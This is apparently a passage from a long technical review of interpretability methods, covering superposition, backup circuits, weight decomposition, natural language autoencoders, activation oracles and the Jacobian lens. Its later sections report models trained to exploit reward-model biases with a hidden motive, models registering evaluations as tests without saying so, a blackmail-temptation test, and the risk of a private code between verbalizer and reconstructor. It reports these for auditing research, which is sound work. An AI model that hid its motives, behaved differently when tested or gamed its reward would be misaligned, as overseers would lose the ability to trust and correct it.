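Comparing the number of neurons with the number of dimensions supports the claim about the residual stream. By inneratom-ai's figures, the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, all writing to a stream with only thousands of dimensions, so their output vectors have to overlap. Shone and Dunlap's fixed basis makes this overlap more significant, because neurons in different layers use the same directions for the same meanings.

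The effect depends on how many neurons are active. In a stream of 4,000 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically overlap by about 1/√4000, or 0.016. If k neurons each write at strength 1 in random directions, a later neuron that reads another direction typically picks up noise of about √(k/4000). The noise is about 0.16 with 100 active neurons and about 1 with 4,000, which is as large as the signal from a single neuron. Real output vectors are not random, and training can make harmful overlaps rare, but this estimate shows why the number of active neurons per token matters even when every neuron has a clear meaning.

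As in the toy model, this crowding can make weights misleading. If one neuron writes the vector w and a later neuron reads along u, the direct connection between them, called a virtual weight, is u·w. It can be large even if the two neurons are unrelated. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

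Anthropic researchers had earlier seen possible examples of interference in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where many pairs of features had a virtual weight between them but were never active together over millions of tokens. The researchers had no independent evidence that these weights were interference. Turner and colleagues therefore trained a one-layer transformer and broke it down into virtual weights between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. They scored each weight for effectiveness, which is the size of its effect on the model's outputs, and for helpfulness, which also accounts for whether the effect is good or bad. A large weight could have almost no effect on real text, or a considerable effect that makes the model worse. In either case, it would not belong in a description of what the model has learned to do.

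If researchers could identify these weights reliably, they might be able to delete them and read the rest as a description of the model that holds for every input. In an earlier toy model, a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the circuit researchers had trained the model to implement. But deleting weights this way has the same weakness as ablating weak activations, because a weight that looks irrelevant on the texts tested may matter on others.

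Turner and colleagues start from the older view that neurons are polysemantic, but the interference they describe between virtual weights does not depend on it. They point out that this interference would remain even with a perfect set of features, because the features would have to communicate through the narrow residual stream. The same applies to monosemantic neurons, so even if Cammarata is right about every neuron, the connections between them could still be hard to interpret.

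### Losing the reason for dictionaries

If features do not share neurons, researchers lose the main reason for training large dictionaries on MLP activations. An SAE with eight times as many entries as neurons would mostly divide broad concepts into narrower ones. Transcoders would also be harder to justify, since they only approximate what the neurons compute. SAEs for the residual stream would still have a purpose if Linsefors is right, because the stream would still hold many overlapping features.

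If the assumption that neurons are in superposition failed, interpretability would become easier. The part of the network with most of the parameters would not have the problem that superposition was supposed to create and dictionaries were supposed to solve. Most other failures would make interpretability harder. If addition and scaling failed, for example, researchers would lose methods and gain nothing.

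Neurons also avoid several problems with SAEs. Everyone who studies the same model gets the same neurons, whereas an SAE's features can vary with its random seed. Together the neurons reproduce the MLP's output exactly, and no sparsity penalty encourages one neuron to absorb part of another's function. Researchers can still disagree about what a neuron means, but not about whether it exists. However, retraining the model might produce different neurons.

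The first practical comparisons are encouraging. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training a classifier or labelling examples. These neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword searches or searches for similar passages, but not as well as trained classifiers. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training.

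Even if every neuron were clean, neurons alone would not be enough, because attention heads do part of the computation, such as building Haiku's curve for character counts. A curve like this can extend across many neurons, as it does across many SAE entries, and labeling the neurons individually would again hide its shape. A complete list of neurons would help with safety because any dangerous mechanism in the MLPs must involve neurons on the list. An investigator could still overlook the mechanism if it works through a rare second function that a neuron's description leaves out.

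## Facts, backups and circuits: is computation local?

Even if every neuron had a clear function, a prediction that depended on hundreds of thousands of them would be hard to explain. Short explanations need locality, and researchers have used that word for three different claims about a behaviour:

- Sparse use. For each input x there is a small set of components S(x) that is enough. With everything else off, the model gives nearly the same output.
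- Reuse. One small set S is enough for every input that calls for the behaviour.
- No backup. Switching off S destroys the behaviour, because no other components take over.

A lookup table with a separate entry for each fact has sparse use without reuse. Two identical attention heads that can each do the job alone have sparse use and reuse, but each is a backup for the other. A calculation with a million indispensable steps has neither backups nor sparse use.

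Someone who wants to delete dangerous knowledge from a model needs there to be no backup, or has to find every backup.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

The best-known evidence for locality comes from work on how models recall facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used a method they called causal tracing. They first ran a large version of GPT-2 on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the model no longer gave that answer. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the first run. If the model answered "Seattle" again, the restored state carried the information needed for the answer.

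Across about a thousand facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by about 19 percentage points on average. Restoring the MLP outputs in a band of middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered as much as 6.6 of those points. Restoring the attention outputs at that token recovered at most 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs store facts about a subject and retrieve them when its name is complete.

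They tested this by rewriting facts. They treated an MLP's second weight matrix W as a memory that turns a key k, the neuron activations for the subject, into a value v = Wk. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, they searched for a value v⁎ that makes the model answer "Rome" and changed the matrix. In simplified form, the change is

W′ = W + (v⁎ − Wk⁎) k⁎ᵀ / (k⁎ᵀk⁎),

where k⁎ is the key for the Eiffel Tower. Multiplying W′ by k⁎ gives v⁎, while any key at right angles to k⁎ keeps its old value. (The published version also allows for how keys usually vary, which protects other facts better.) The edited models often gave the new answer to rephrased questions too.

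If a fact is stored in the layer where tracing finds it, editing should work best in that layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and found almost no relation between tracing results and editing success. The choice of layer explained about 95% of the variation in how well edits worked, and knowing where tracing had located the fact barely improved the prediction. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little.

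The two results are compatible because an edit adds a signal strong enough to override the rest of the model, without having to remove anything, and many layers may be able to do that. A successful edit shows that a layer can control the answer, much as a steering vector can control a behaviour without resembling the model's own representation. Tracing shows that information passes through a location in one kind of corrupted run. Neither experiment tests whether the model can retrieve the fact another way.

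Some facts can be accessed through a very small part of a model. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found single neurons that can be used to control what a model recalls about a particular person or place. This worked more often for popular subjects, and some subjects had no single neuron that worked reliably.

### Two paths that hide each other

A small example shows why the usual tests can miss a second route. Two paths, A and B, supply the answer "Paris" with strengths a and b. A later layer gives "Paris" a score of s = 4 × min(1, a + b). The only alternative, "Rome", has a score of 0, so the probability of "Paris" is 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

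In the parallel version of this network, both paths are normally active, so a = b = 1. In the backup version, B reads A's output and makes up any shortfall below 1, so b = max(0, 1 − a) unless B is off.

| Paths switched off | a and b, parallel version | a and b, backup version | Score for "Paris" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 4 | 98% |
| A | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 4 | 98% |
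| B | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 4 | 98% |
| Both | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 50% |

A researcher who ablates one path at a time measures an effect of 0 for each of A and B and drops them from the circuit, even though ablating both together has an effect of 4.

The row with B off also shows how tracing and ablation can seem to disagree. A researcher can reach that state by switching B off, or by switching both paths off and then restoring A. The ablation shows that B is unnecessary, and the restoration shows that A is sufficient. Both statements are true, but neither gives the whole mechanism. The ablation results are identical for the two versions, so the researcher has to tell them apart by looking at the undisturbed run, where B is active in one and silent in the other.

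Ablating neurons in pairs would solve the problem when a behaviour has two paths, but the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B make about 105 billion pairs. A behaviour with three paths would require testing triples.

### Models that repair themselves

Real models contain something like the backup version. Wang, Variengien and colleagues described an early case in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 identifies who receives an object in a sentence. A few attention heads copy the right name to the output. When the researchers switched those heads off, other heads that had contributed little began to copy the name instead.

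In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind switched off whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model and found that a later attention layer often compensated. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity, can't explain this because the model was trained without it.

Some of the apparent repair involves no backup. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of the leading answer. Suppose earlier components give an answer a score of 6 and a late MLP halves it to 3. If a researcher ablates a head that contributed 2 of the 6, the MLP halves the remaining 4 to 2. The final score falls by 1 instead of 2, although no other component has replaced the head's contribution.

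Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found a second source of this kind in the final normalisation step. Ablating a head often shortens the final vector, and normalisation then scales up everything that remains. This rescaling could make up for as much as 30% of a head's direct effect. They studied ordinary text instead of one chosen task and found repair in several families of models. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, and on some the model overcorrected.

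A weak ablation effect can therefore mean that a component does nothing, that another component does the same job, or that later layers reduce the effect of any change. Only the second possibility counts against the claim that there is no backup.

### Neurons that vote

The most recent evidence again suggests that models recall facts by several routes. Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually keeps a fact unless they change many neurons. When they checked what those neurons contribute to the output, they found that most represented concepts related to the fact. Recall runs along several paths, each of which a person can interpret, so the difficulty of deleting a fact doesn't show that its computation is too spread out to understand.

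In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined one such group and found six neurons, spread over six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that raise the probability of words starting with a vowel after "an". Removing all six greatly changed the model's predictions on most prompts ending in "an", while removing six random neurons changed almost nothing. The prediction was largely preserved when they kept the six, plus four neurons that are important on a large share of all prompts, and turned off the rest of the roughly 86,000 MLP neurons in those layers.

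They then kept only these ten neurons in the six layers and removed members of the group in every combination. The table gives the average divergence from the model's normal predictions over 100 prompts, where 0 means no change.

| Removed from the group of six | Divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one neuron | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest neuron and one partner | 0.65 |
| The same two and a third | 2.20 |
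| All six | 4.56 |

The strongest neuron produces most of the effect when it is the only one left, but removing it barely affects the model when the other five are present. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. Ablating neurons one at a time would have missed this mechanism, even though it has only six neurons.

Other groups lack this protection. In one group that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Backup therefore varies by behaviour, and researchers have to test for it each time.

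### How much of a model small groups explain

Shilov and colleagues found these groups without choosing behaviours in advance. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated which neurons most influenced the next word. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance, and a clustering algorithm divided the resulting graph into groups of at most 128 neurons. On new prompts, a group counted as an explanation if removing it disrupted the prediction and keeping it preserved the prediction when the other MLP neurons in the same layers were turned off. The second test left on a few neurons that are important on many prompts.

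At least one group passed in at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, compared with 3% for randomly shuffled groups. The share fell to 8.7% when a group had to account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% when it had to account for at least twelve. These are partial explanations, since attention and all the other layers kept working normally. Groups for common phrases such as "each other" explained 31% of the covered prompts, while groups for retrieval and computation explained only 3%. The method examines only the last token of each prompt, so it misses mechanisms that span several positions.

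Grammar gives the clearest evidence of reuse. Groups for grammatical functions made up only 2.9% of those that Shilov and colleagues classified, but they covered 15% of the explained prompts. Arora and colleagues found that about a hundred MLP neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) followed such neurons through the training of Pythia models. It measured the smallest set at the subject's position that was at least 50% necessary and sufficient for agreement. In the 1-billion-parameter model, this set shrank from 42 neurons at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000. All 21 had belonged to the earlier set, and 18 were still in the set at the end of training. The paper concludes that circuits become sparser after a model learns agreement, though not steadily, as the set was back up to 41 neurons at step 50,000.

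A model can also reuse components across tasks. The base-10 addition that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B depends on 28 neurons in one layer, and the model uses them for sums, months, weekdays and hours. A researcher who studied only calendar tasks would have identified the neurons correctly but described their function too narrowly.

Anthropic's circuit tracing, which produces the attribution graphs described earlier, is more ambitious because it aims to follow a prediction from the prompt to the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The one-quarter figure is a judgement about prompts the researchers selected, so it cannot be compared directly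 with the 10.3%.

The correction terms in these graphs are a large part of the problem. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10, of which earlier units supply 6 and error terms supply 4. An error term has connections to later units but none from earlier ones, so the graph doesn't show where the 4 came from. The corrections also hide how much the dictionary misses. In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, the best replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original only about half the time when run without corrections.

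Researchers also prune the graphs to make them readable. If 200 units each contribute 0.01 to a score, pruning may remove all of them, although together they contribute 2. A small graph is weak evidence that the computation is sparse, because pruning produces small graphs even when the computation is dense. If a graph fails, the computation may be dense, or the dictionary may just be poor.

### Decomposing the weights

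Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of simple parts and trains those parts so that each input uses only a few, instead of looking for sparse use afterwards. The first version, discussed in the interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (Filan, 2025), estimated each part's importance from gradients and kept only the highest-ranked parts active. Each part was as large as the network, so a thousand parts needed a thousand times the network's memory.

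A second version, stochastic parameter decomposition, made the parts much smaller and tested them by switching them off at random. Its successor, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), switches them off in whatever way does the most damage. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), from Goodfire, applied VPD to a small but complete language model.

VPD writes each weight matrix as

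W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ + Δ.

Each part uᵢvᵢᵀ reads one direction, vᵢ, and writes one direction, uᵢ, so it has the same form as the edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Adding the remainder Δ makes the sum of the parts equal the original matrix exactly, and training keeps Δ small. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets the method separate mechanisms that overlap.

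A second network looks at the activations and gives every part an importance gᵢ between 0 and 1 at each token. VPD then runs the model with altered matrices

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + mₙuₙvₙᵀ + m_ΔΔ, where gᵢ ≤ mᵢ ≤ 1.

A part with importance 1 has to stay fully on. A part with importance 0 may take any strength from 0 to 1, and Δ may vary in the same way. In outline, training minimises

(change in the model's output) + λ(g₁ᵖ + g₂ᵖ + … + gₙᵖ) + (penalty on frequently used parts) + (size of Δ).

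The second term pushes importances towards zero, which is how VPD enforces "few parts per input". The first term prevents VPD from marking every part as unimportant. VPD computes the first term partly with random strengths and partly with strengths that an optimiser adjusts to change the output as much as possible. The penalty on frequent use makes VPD less likely to merge mechanisms into one part when they operate on different inputs.

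Varying the strengths is a stricter test than switching off all the unimportant parts together. Suppose one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Switching off both leaves the score unchanged, so the simpler test would discard both. Switching off either one alone changes the score by 5, so VPD has to mark both as important. The online post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that the adversarial test seemed important for finding the right parts, and suggests that this casts some doubt on subnetworks found by other methods. That doubt applies to the groups of neurons in Llama, because Shilov and colleagues switched off all the outside neurons at once.

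The same strictness discourages feature splitting, which works only if the narrow parts that don't fit the current input stay off. Under VPD, those parts would also turn partly on and spoil the output. When Braun and colleagues gave VPD between half and four times its usual number of parts, it used about the same number each time. Transcoders, by contrast, used more units when they had larger dictionaries.

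But VPD's objective does not detect backups. In the example with two paths to "Paris", VPD can give A an importance of 1 and B an importance of 0. A then always stays on, so the output is right whatever happens to B. Giving B importance too would only increase the penalty. A low count of important parts is thus evidence of sparse use, but deleting those parts might not remove the behaviour.

### What VPD recovered

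The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD had 38,912 parts available for the model's 24 matrices and used about 10,000. On average, 205 of them, or 2.1% of those in use, were important at each token. Many were easy to describe. In one attention layer, a part on the query side responds to forms of the verb "to be", and a part on the key side responds to words such as "there" and "it" that often precede that verb. How much one token attends to another depends on how well the first token's query matches the second token's key. Braun and colleagues also used the parts to edit by hand how the model predicts emoticons.

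Most of the query and key parts that VPD finds extend across several attention heads. If the model computes with each part as a unit, the same computation will look spread out to a researcher who treats heads as the components and local to one who uses VPD's parts. Whether a computation is local therefore depends partly on how the researcher divides the network.

How well the 205 parts reproduce the model depends on what happens to the rest. Braun and colleagues judged each reproduction by finding the point in training at which the original model had the same loss as the reproduction. The figures below leave out Δ.

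| Parts left on | Loss | Share of training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

This is a respectable result, since VPD replaces a whole network and inserting just one SAE into GPT-4 left about 10% by the same measure. But the model does better with the "unimportant" parts set to random strengths than with them removed, which suggests that together they do something useful.

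The adversarial results are worse. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful strengths, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. The search could change only parts that VPD had classified as unimportant. Braun and colleagues argue that a correct decomposition need not survive every such attack. This is reasonable, because a long enough search may find combinations that have nothing to do with normal operation. But there is no agreed point at which to stop the search, so it is unclear how much of the failure is due to the decomposition.

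### The same premises in a new place

VPD does not need concepts to be directions in activation space, and it can decompose attention layers, which SAEs and transcoders handle badly. On its standard objective, VPD preserved more of the model's performance than transcoders did with the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when the objectives were matched, though VPD's results depended less on the choice of objective.

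The assumption of sparsity remains, but it now applies to the weights. Braun and colleagues assume that a network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, and they write that a network without such modularity could not be decomposed. Their results therefore cannot test the assumption very well, because the training would look for sparse parts in any network. In the discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one commenter points out that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token, as it would in a dense computation.

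The interference that Turner and colleagues studied remains too, because choosing parts from the weights does not widen the residual stream. The MLPs show less sign of crowding. Linsefors relies on VPD to argue that neurons are not in superposition. VPD found roughly 10,000 parts, including those in attention, which is fewer than the model's 12,288 MLP neurons. But VPD penalises the number of important parts, so it may miss rare ones, and a model with 67 million parameters might have less to store than a large one.

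VPD's stable number of parts is some evidence that there is one correct decomposition, but two runs could use the same number of parts and still divide the weights differently. Comparing the parts found with different random seeds would be a better test, as it was for SAEs.

### What a spread-out computation would look like

A failed search for a small circuit does not prove that none exists, because the data may include too few examples or the method may rank components badly. A claim that some computation is irreducibly spread out therefore needs positive evidence beyond failed searches. A successful search is also ambiguous, since *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* stresses that several circuits can fit the same network.

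One such sign is that carefully chosen components matter no more than random ones. For example, if 10,000 neurons each supply 1/10,000 of a signal, any 1,000 of them supply 10%. The rule about "an" is different, because six chosen neurons matter much more than six random ones.

This sign is not enough, because a different division of the network might make the computation simple. If all 10,000 neurons write along the same direction, a single part that reads their sum is enough to describe the whole mechanism. But one can always call the entire network one part, so the claim has to name the kinds of parts it covers and limit how complicated each can be. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that deciding where one circuit ends and another begins, which earlier accounts had treated as a detail, is the central unsolved problem.

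As models get larger, the number of parts needed for a behaviour should stay about the same if the behaviour has a small fixed mechanism, and grow in proportion to the model if the computation is fully spread out. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model that inneratom-ai tested, the number of neurons needed per token grew roughly as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.84. That is close to proportional, but it concerns general prediction, and a larger model may simply do more things at once. A test of whether computation is local would have to follow one behaviour that every model in a family performs equally well.

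The strongest evidence would combine these signs. For one such behaviour, the number of parts needed would grow almost in proportion to the model's size, and chosen sets of parts would do little better than random ones, whether the parts were neurons, dictionary entries or pieces of weight matrices. The same methods would also have to find small mechanisms that researchers had planted in networks of the same sizes. Without that control, the result might only show that the methods fail on large networks.

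## Reading activations without a dictionary: what would survive

If a computation were spread over most of a large network, no short list of parts would explain it. Researchers could still ask the narrower question of what information the network holds at a given point. Since late 2025, several groups have published methods for answering it in ordinary words, without first learning a dictionary or finding a circuit.

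### From activation to text and back

An SAE compresses an activation into a list of strengths and then reconstructs it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does the same with a few paragraphs of English in place of the list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several of Anthropic's Claude models. The method has three steps:

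1. The researchers run the target model on a text, record the activation h at one token in a middle or late layer, and scale it to length one.
2. A copy of the target, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which h replaces the embedding of one token. It writes a description z of under 500 tokens.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z and nothing else, and a linear map with an offset turns its last activation into an estimate ĥ.

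Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more probable if it led to a good reconstruction.

This objective does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. In early runs, some descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers now begin by training both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to the token, and they penalize the verbalizer for drifting too far. To check for a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely on what the words mean.

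The share of variance explained was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

### What the descriptions got right

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such case, the descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. An SAE or a probe might have shown the same thing, but a researcher would have needed a reason to look for Russian.

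Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited descriptions to test whether they mattered to the model's output. When Opus 4.6 completes a couplet about grabbing a carrot, it ends with "rabbit", and the description at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the couplet then ended differently, most often with "mouse" or "house". This is ordinary steering, so it again depends on the assumption that adding a vector has the intended effect.

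The most practical result comes from an auditing game. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit known biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned from text that reward models favor chocolate. An AI auditor then had to find the motive behind dozens of such habits without seeing the training data. According to Anthropic's research summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15% of the time, while auditors without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools.

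The verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights held the same information from the documents about reward models. When a description names the fictional study in those documents, the name might come from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights. An auditor can use the name in either case as a clue to what the model has learned, but a researcher who wants to know what the model represented at that token needs to know which source the name came from.

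### What they got wrong

NLA descriptions often contain false claims, and the rate did not fall during training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking a single claim.

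The claims that matter for safety are about the model's reasoning, and these are harder to check than claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied evaluation awareness, meaning that a model represents its situation as a test. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and below 1% on real conversations from Claude's website.

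The measure also rose when the researchers steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered away from it. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged. This is fairly good evidence that the descriptions track something real, but the percentages themselves mean little because they depend on how many tokens were sampled. If descriptions were independent of one another, 26% of responses would correspond to about 0.6% of descriptions, and sampling 10 tokens instead of 50 would have given about 6% of responses.

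In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the NLA's descriptions showed less awareness of being tested than the model openly expressed. The model remarked that this might be a test, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to that remark did not mention the possibility.

An NLA doesn't rely on most of the assumptions behind dictionaries. It doesn't require that concepts be directions, that only a few be present at once, or that there be one correct list of features. It can in principle handle a curve like the one for character counts, though scaling every activation to length one discards anything the model stores only in the length. It still assumes a weak form of locality, because it reads one token at one layer. In the auditing game, an NLA trained on a later layer described the model's specific habits but never mentioned reward models.

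In exchange, researchers have to trust the verbalizer and the reconstructor, which are themselves neural networks that nobody has explained.

### Asking an activation a question

An NLA decides for itself what to describe. An activation oracle answers the researcher's own question, such as "What is the secret word?" Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models by giving them activations as an extra kind of input. The prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation, and the researchers add the activations to the oracle's residual stream at those tokens, in its first layer. Training then minimises

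−log p(correct answer | question, activations).

This requires examples with known answers. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a LessWrong post, puts the number of examples at about a million. In about 600,000 of them, the answer is the words just before or after the token that the activation came from, so no human has to label them. The rest include yes/no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive, and questions about a model with hidden instructions, such as an instruction to act like a pirate.

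Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on four auditing tasks unlike the training examples. In one, another model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of the four tasks, although they had been trained only on activations from the original models, before the extra training that added the secrets. In a task about a model that had become misaligned, the researchers gave the oracle the difference between the activations of the altered and the original model. This works only if subtraction isolates the change, so this use of the oracle again depends on a linear assumption.

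Oracles do not otherwise need linearity, sparsity or a fixed list of features. They can also take activations from several tokens at once, so they depend less on locality than an NLA. But they face the dilemma that Sutter and colleagues described for causal abstraction, where a flexible enough map solves the task by itself. An oracle is a whole language model, so it is a very flexible map. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a summary of the work, gives the example of a model that represents several details about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle reading those activations could draw that conclusion itself and report it as the model's belief.

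Later tests suggest that this happens in practice. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, researchers gave a model a logic puzzle with key information missing, and the oracle could not identify what the model was confused about. It was better at explaining why a model reversed an earlier step in its reasoning, but its correct answers seemed mostly to repeat keywords from nearby text. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle answered mostly from its own knowledge. It was more useful on tasks close to its training, such as detecting subtle steering before it affected the text.

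When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles, simply rewording the question shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. They give more weight to unprompted descriptions. Asking an oracle whether a model represents the user as Russian already supplies a plausible answer, a hint that an NLA doesn't get.

One basic control is to ask the oracle the same question without an activation. If it does equally well, its answer didn't come from the activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* changed the training data so that the activations contain enough information to answer the question, but copying nearby text is not enough. The new oracles were significantly less vague and made up less, but the improvement was modest. A post about the same project calls the capability gains marginal.

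### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, also from Anthropic, does not use a second model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to know which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either now or later in the text. They measured how a small change to the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t changes the final layer's output at position t′. For small changes this relation is linear, and its matrix of slopes is called a Jacobian. They averaged it over positions and over a thousand prompts:

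J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t.

Each layer therefore gets one matrix, which replaces all the layers after it. To read an activation, the researchers compute

softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)),

where norm is the model's last normalisation step, W_U is the matrix that turns final activations into scores for each token, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. An older method, the logit lens, leaves J_ℓ out. Billa used the same shortcut to predict where steering would work. It is reasonable in late layers but less reliable in early ones, where the model represents things differently. The Jacobian lens corrects for this, though its readings are also mostly noise in the first third of the model.

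The lens has no training objective, which removes one source of error. The tuned lens, a related method, trains its matrices to match the model's final predictions, and the researchers found that it tends to show the final answer early and miss the intermediate steps.

In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to silently work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens's top words moved through the layers from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven", then to the next piece of "crookedly". In another experiment, the model silently counted the characters in each line. After a 40-character line, the lens gave "forty", with "39", "41" and "43" ranked just below. Like an SAE's entries for character counts, these readings are correct but do not reveal the curve along which the model represents the counts.

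The researchers also tested whether the model uses these directions. They asked it to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, then swapped the direction for its choice with the direction for another item, such as rugby. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. They then took an ordinary vector for each concept, computed as a difference of averages, and split it into a sum of up to 16 lens directions and a remainder. The sum contained only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, yet swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder at the same strength succeeded in 5%, which fell to zero when they also prevented the concept from re-entering the lens directions in later layers.

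This result bears on every method evaluated by reconstruction. Sums of a few lens directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations, but they determined what the model could report. Squared error weights each direction by its size, regardless of its importance, so an SAE or NLA that explains 80% of the variance could in principle miss this part entirely.

### One linear map per layer

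The Jacobian lens keeps more of the old premises than the other two methods. It assumes that a word's effect corresponds to one direction at each layer, and that one average describes that effect in every context. Suppose later layers compute ReLU(x − 1) from the strength x of some direction, and x is above 1 at a third of the positions. The slope is 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere, so the average slope is 1/3. The lens estimates an effect of 1 at x = 3, where the true effect is 2, and an effect of 0.3 at x = 0.9, where the true effect is zero. A direction that changes meaning with its length, like Hewitt's steering vectors, would cause more serious errors.

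The lens also has a dictionary, with one direction per token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than dimensions, so many combinations of these directions can describe the same activation. Gurnee and colleagues choose one by allowing only a few directions at once, typically 25 at most, a limit they call somewhat arbitrary. They therefore still assume sparsity when they list the concepts present, but not when they only rank words. The dictionary's entries come with labels and do not depend on a random seed. However, a concept needs a single-token name to have an entry, although some extensions of the lens can handle longer phrases.

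A concept can also affect the output without appearing in the lens readings. The researchers gave the model passages in the past tense and asked it to predict the next word. The model predicted a word that fitted the tense, but "past" never appeared in the readings. "Past" did appear once they asked the model when the events took place. So even if the lens shows no sign of deception, the model may be using the concept without being ready to name it.

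Anthropic published a refinement, the J++ lens, in October 2026. It groups the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians into a single matrix per layer using learned weights. It also changes how the slopes are computed and filters out spurious words. In tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. The method keeps the linear premise because it still applies one matrix to every activation at a layer. Using a different map for each kind of activation would have relaxed that premise. The weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings, so the improvement apparently comes from removing noise.

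### What reading leaves out

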